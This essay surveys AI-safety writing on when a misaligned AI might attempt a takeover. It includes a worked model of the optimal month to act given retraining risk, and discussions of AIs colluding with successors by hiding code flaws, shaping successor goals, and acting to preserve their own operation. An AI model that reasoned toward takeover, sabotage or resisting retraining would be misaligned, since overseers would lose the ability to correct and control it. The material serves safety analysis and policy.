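To show why the size of a goal matters, Carlsmith compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants at least one. The first AI might expect to make 10^70 paperclips after a takeover, but only a dozen before its developers notice and retrain it, so it would attempt a takeover even with a tiny chance of success. The second AI gets nearly everything it wants from its first paperclip. It could still use a conquered galaxy to make spares and recheck the count, but it would attempt the conquest only if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Similarly, many people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar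 cheque, but few try to start a billion-dollar company.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to cooperate is worth *b*. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is higher than *b*. For the AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, *b* is almost zero. If *b* is 0.99 for the AI that wants only one paperclip, that AI needs a chance of success above 99 percent.

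In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith also considers how bad the AI thinks failure would be and how much it objects to what it would have to do to take over. For example, an AI trained not to lie might give up a plan that required lying. He thinks both factors matter much less if the AI can easily take over in many different ways, because it is unlikely to fail and can probably find a way that its training didn't rule out. The classic arguments for AI risk mostly assume an AI this powerful, and he doesn't think they apply straightforwardly to weaker ones.

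An AI with limited goals would have no reason of its own to double industrial output every year, but its owners might still tell it to. If an AI obeys its operator, people decide how fast it transforms the world. But it would not necessarily care whether everyone else consents, so a company or government could order it to seize power.

### Would the AIs work together?

Copies of one AI would probably share its goals, but a takeover might also need help from AIs that other companies trained, or from later models. Carlsmith considers an AI that can't escape but could hide a flaw in code for a model two generations later to use. If similar training gives both models the same goals, the earlier one has a reason to help without any agreement. If their goals differ, it would need to expect something in return from the later model, which doesn't exist yet and could refuse.

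Yudkowsky has suggested that AIs could solve this problem by reading each other's code to check promises, or by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith thinks this assumes a lot about AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people. He is more worried that AIs will have similar goals by default, since companies train them in similar ways.

If many AIs have different goals, a takeover is worth less to each of them. An AI at a second-tier company might expect a general AI uprising in a few years but get little or none of the power afterwards. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that such an AI might do better by trading and getting rich legally. The commenter adds that even if taking over became easier, it might also be less beneficial compared with a compromise.

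The host of the AXRP interview with Lifland describes a related argument by Guive Assadi that AIs expecting more capable ones to replace them have a reason to protect property rights, including people's, because they may one day need that protection themselves. Lifland doubts this would last, because there are limits to intelligence and the most advanced AIs might not expect anything better to come along.

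Carlsmith points out that people who relied on several powerful AIs to keep each other in check could still lose control if each AI separately stopped taking instructions. Rivalry between AIs also gives everyone a reason to expand, as Binder argues it does for countries and companies. A world of competing AIs might therefore have a slower takeover but faster industrial growth.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

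An AI that is getting stronger has a reason to wait, and it may lose very little by waiting. The best-known calculation of how much is lost by delay concerns human civilisation. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that we lose about 10^29 potential simulated human lives for every second that we delay colonising our supercluster of galaxies. He still concludes that reducing the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 10 million years is only 1 percent of a billion.

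The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to use as many galaxies as possible and doesn't care when. It should wait a century if that adds even a thousandth of a percentage point to its chance of success. Lifland's point about lost galaxies uses the same comparison.

Bostrom's conclusion changes for people who care mainly about those already alive. They have a reason to hurry, because many people alive today will die before the benefits arrive. An AI could have a similar reason if it cared about something that wouldn't last, such as a task with a deadline or its own continued operation.

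An AI that waits also risks losing its chance. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* imagines a model that has just finished training. The model knows that its developers will soon train it further, perhaps giving it different goals, and that a competitor may release a stronger model. The essay argues that such an AI might do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds. Developers might also discover what the AI is planning, or cancel the project for unrelated reasons. *Can the AI afford to wait* guesses that cancellation is a smaller risk than further training, but one the AI can do less about.

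How much replacement matters to an AI depends on what its successor wants. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses AIs that have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future themselves. Such an AI could still get some of what it wants if its successor happens to share its goals, rewards it for its help, or picks up its goals during training. Redwood Research doubts that the AI could reliably arrange this in secret. The AI's developers failed to give it the goals they intended, so it might fail in the same way with its successor.

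In *AI 2027*, the AI succeeds in shaping its successor's goals. It slows progress on capabilities to give itself more time, and Lifland guesses that it puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers would. An AI that can shape its successor's goals has much less reason to hurry. Lifland thinks an AI that can't do so has the strongest case for trying to escape.

### How long would it wait?

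In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AI would gain more than it loses by seizing control. In the model, the AI earns one unit of reward for each period it keeps running, but people may shut it down in any period. A takeover reduces its reward once but permanently ends the risk of shutdown. The AI's discount factor is the value it puts on a reward one period later compared with the same reward now.

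For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period, cooperating forever is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the process, so it is better off taking over if it loses less than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.5, taking over is worse than cooperating even if the AI loses nothing in the process and the risk of shutdown is 50 percent. If the AI cares enough about not harming or disobeying people, it never takes over, however patient it is.

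Saklakov's AI either acts immediately or never, because every attempt succeeds and waiting brings no advantage. He notes that the answer would be more complicated if the AI's chances improved over time. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests handling that case by weighing how fast the chance of success improves against how fast the AI's goals are likely to change.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds in month *t*, and *h* the monthly risk that the AI loses its opportunity. The chance that it still has the opportunity after *t* months is e^(−*ht*), so the chance that a plan to act in month *t* succeeds is

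*p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*).

Waiting pays as long as

*p*′/*p* > *h*,

where *p*′ is the amount by which *p* rises each month. In words, the AI should wait while its chance of success is growing by a larger percentage each month than the risk of losing the opportunity.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of success starts at 20 percent and rises by four percentage points a month, and *h* is 10 percent. At first, waiting a month raises the chance of success by a fifth, which outweighs the 10 percent risk. After five months the chance is 40 percent, and another four points would raise it by only a tenth, which equals the risk, so the best time to act is month five.

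| Monthly risk of losing the opportunity | Best month to act | Chance that an attempt then succeeds | Chance of takeover, seen from month zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 100% | 67% |
| 5% | 15 | 80% | 38% |
| 10% | 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 15% | between 1 and 2 | 27% | 21% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Better monitoring or more frequent retraining would raise *h*. In this example, raising the risk from 5 to 10 percent brings the attempt forward by ten months but cuts the overall chance of a takeover from 38 to 24 percent. People would face earlier attempts by weaker AIs, and more of those attempts would fail. A failed attempt could do a lot of damage, but it would also warn everyone else.

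Impatience has the same effect as extra risk. If the AI values success 5 percent less with each month of delay, *h* rises by 5 percentage points, and the best time to act moves from the fifth month to the second. If it values success 10 percent less with each month, it acts at once.

An AI has less reason to act early if its successor would have similar goals. Suppose *h* is 10 percent a month and consists entirely of the risk of replacement, but a takeover by a successor would be worth 80 percent as much to the AI as its own. The AI then loses only a fifth of the value if it is replaced, so the effective risk is 2 percent a month and the best time to act moves from month five to month 20. According to the essay on "weak" AGI, this is bad for people if none of the AIs wants a future that people would value, because the early ones then keep quiet and people get no warning.

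A faster takeoff shortens the AI's wait but doesn't necessarily lower its chance of success when it acts. If everything happens twice as fast, so that the chance of success rises by eight percentage points a month and *h* is 20 percent, the AI acts after two and a half months instead of five, still with a 40 percent chance of success.

The exact date of a takeover attempt is hard to predict even in this simple model. Acting at once gives the AI a 20 percent chance of taking over, acting in month five gives 24 percent, and waiting a year gives about 20 percent. Being several months early or late lowers its chances only a little, so a small error in its estimate of the risk could shift the attempt by months. A fixed date for retraining would be easier to plan around. If the AI knew that its developers would replace its goals at the end of month three, it would act just before then, with a 32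 percent chance of success.

The model also assumes that the AI reasons well about its own future. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects some early systems to try to break out too soon and others to wait too long. If there are many such AIs, the first attempt will probably come from an unusually impatient or overconfident one, so it may happen well before the best moment for a typical AI.

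People can also change the AI's alternatives to taking over. In the example, an AI that could get half of what it wants by cooperating wouldn't act in month five, because its chance of success would be only 40 percent. Redwood Research proposes paying early AIs to reveal that their goals conflict with people's. A foundation would hold the money and spend it on anything harmless the AI wanted. This would work best with an AI that has little chance of taking over and whose goals cost little to satisfy, but the AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promise.

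Fear on both sides could have the opposite effect. Saklakov argues that if people know an AI would gain by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first. An AI that expects this faces a higher *h*, which gives it a reason to act even sooner.

### When people set the pace

If AI does what its owners want, they decide how fast the world changes, but competition may leave them little choice. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method, and its AI turns out to share its developers' goals. Lifland told AXRP that events otherwise unfold in much the same way, including the rapid growth of robot factories, because the United States and China are still racing. Making the AI safe affects what happens to people much more than it affects the speed of change.

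He and his co-authors also tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but found it very hard to do without unrealistic assumptions about international politics. This shows what a few forecasters found plausible, but it isn't evidence that governments couldn't agree.

How much delay people should accept depends partly on whom they care about. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible over the whole future, Bostrom's figure of 10 million years implies that almost any useful pause is worthwhile. He also considers someone who cares only about people now alive and doesn't expect them to live long enough to benefit from space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each person on average, so reducing its probability by one percentage point would give each person about five more months in expectation. If advanced AI could greatly extend people's lives, they would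 lose more from both delay and extinction.

How long a leading country can delay without losing its lead also depends on how close its rivals are. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced AI stopped improving. On these estimates, a two-week pause would use up about 4 percent of that year, and the leader would lose its lead if it paused for more than a year.

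The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways to slow AI progress. Companies could pause improvements and use all their chips to serve customers, set aside minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, or do their AI research with models that are nine months old. Governments could limit the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. Amodei has argued that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two for safety work.

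Gan examines whether a company can keep within such a risk limit without falling more than a year behind schedule. In his example, going from an automated coder to an AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. To meet the limit, safety research has to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous. This would take about 17 months if the company used all its compute for safety research. The company has 30 months in total, including the year of delay, but it also needs compute to develop the AI.

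Gan finds that the company can do both by starting with safety research alone and then developing the AI on the original schedule with its larger stock of chips. One version reduces the chance of losing control to 8 percent, even though it assumes safety research is less productive than in his main example. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and Gan based his numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research is much less productive, no plan can keep both promises.

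A pause may also delay the change by less than its own length, because companies keep getting more chips. Gan assumes that a company's compute quadruples in a year and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Under his equations, a company that paused for a year and then went back to its usual share of compute for research would complete the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the result by only about five months. To delay it by the whole year, the company would have to use a smaller share of its compute for research after the pause.

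Gan also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger AI from the danger of running an existing one. A pause stops the company from building stronger models but gives the existing AI more time to cause harm. In the wait-or-act model, a pause that keeps the AI from getting stronger also removes its reason to wait. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the AI has a 20 percent chance of success when a pause begins and still faces a 10 percent monthly risk of losing its opportunity. If the AI expects the pause to last longer than about two months, its best choice is to act immediately. A company planning a long pause would therefore need to restrict or switch off any AI that already had a realistic chance of taking over.
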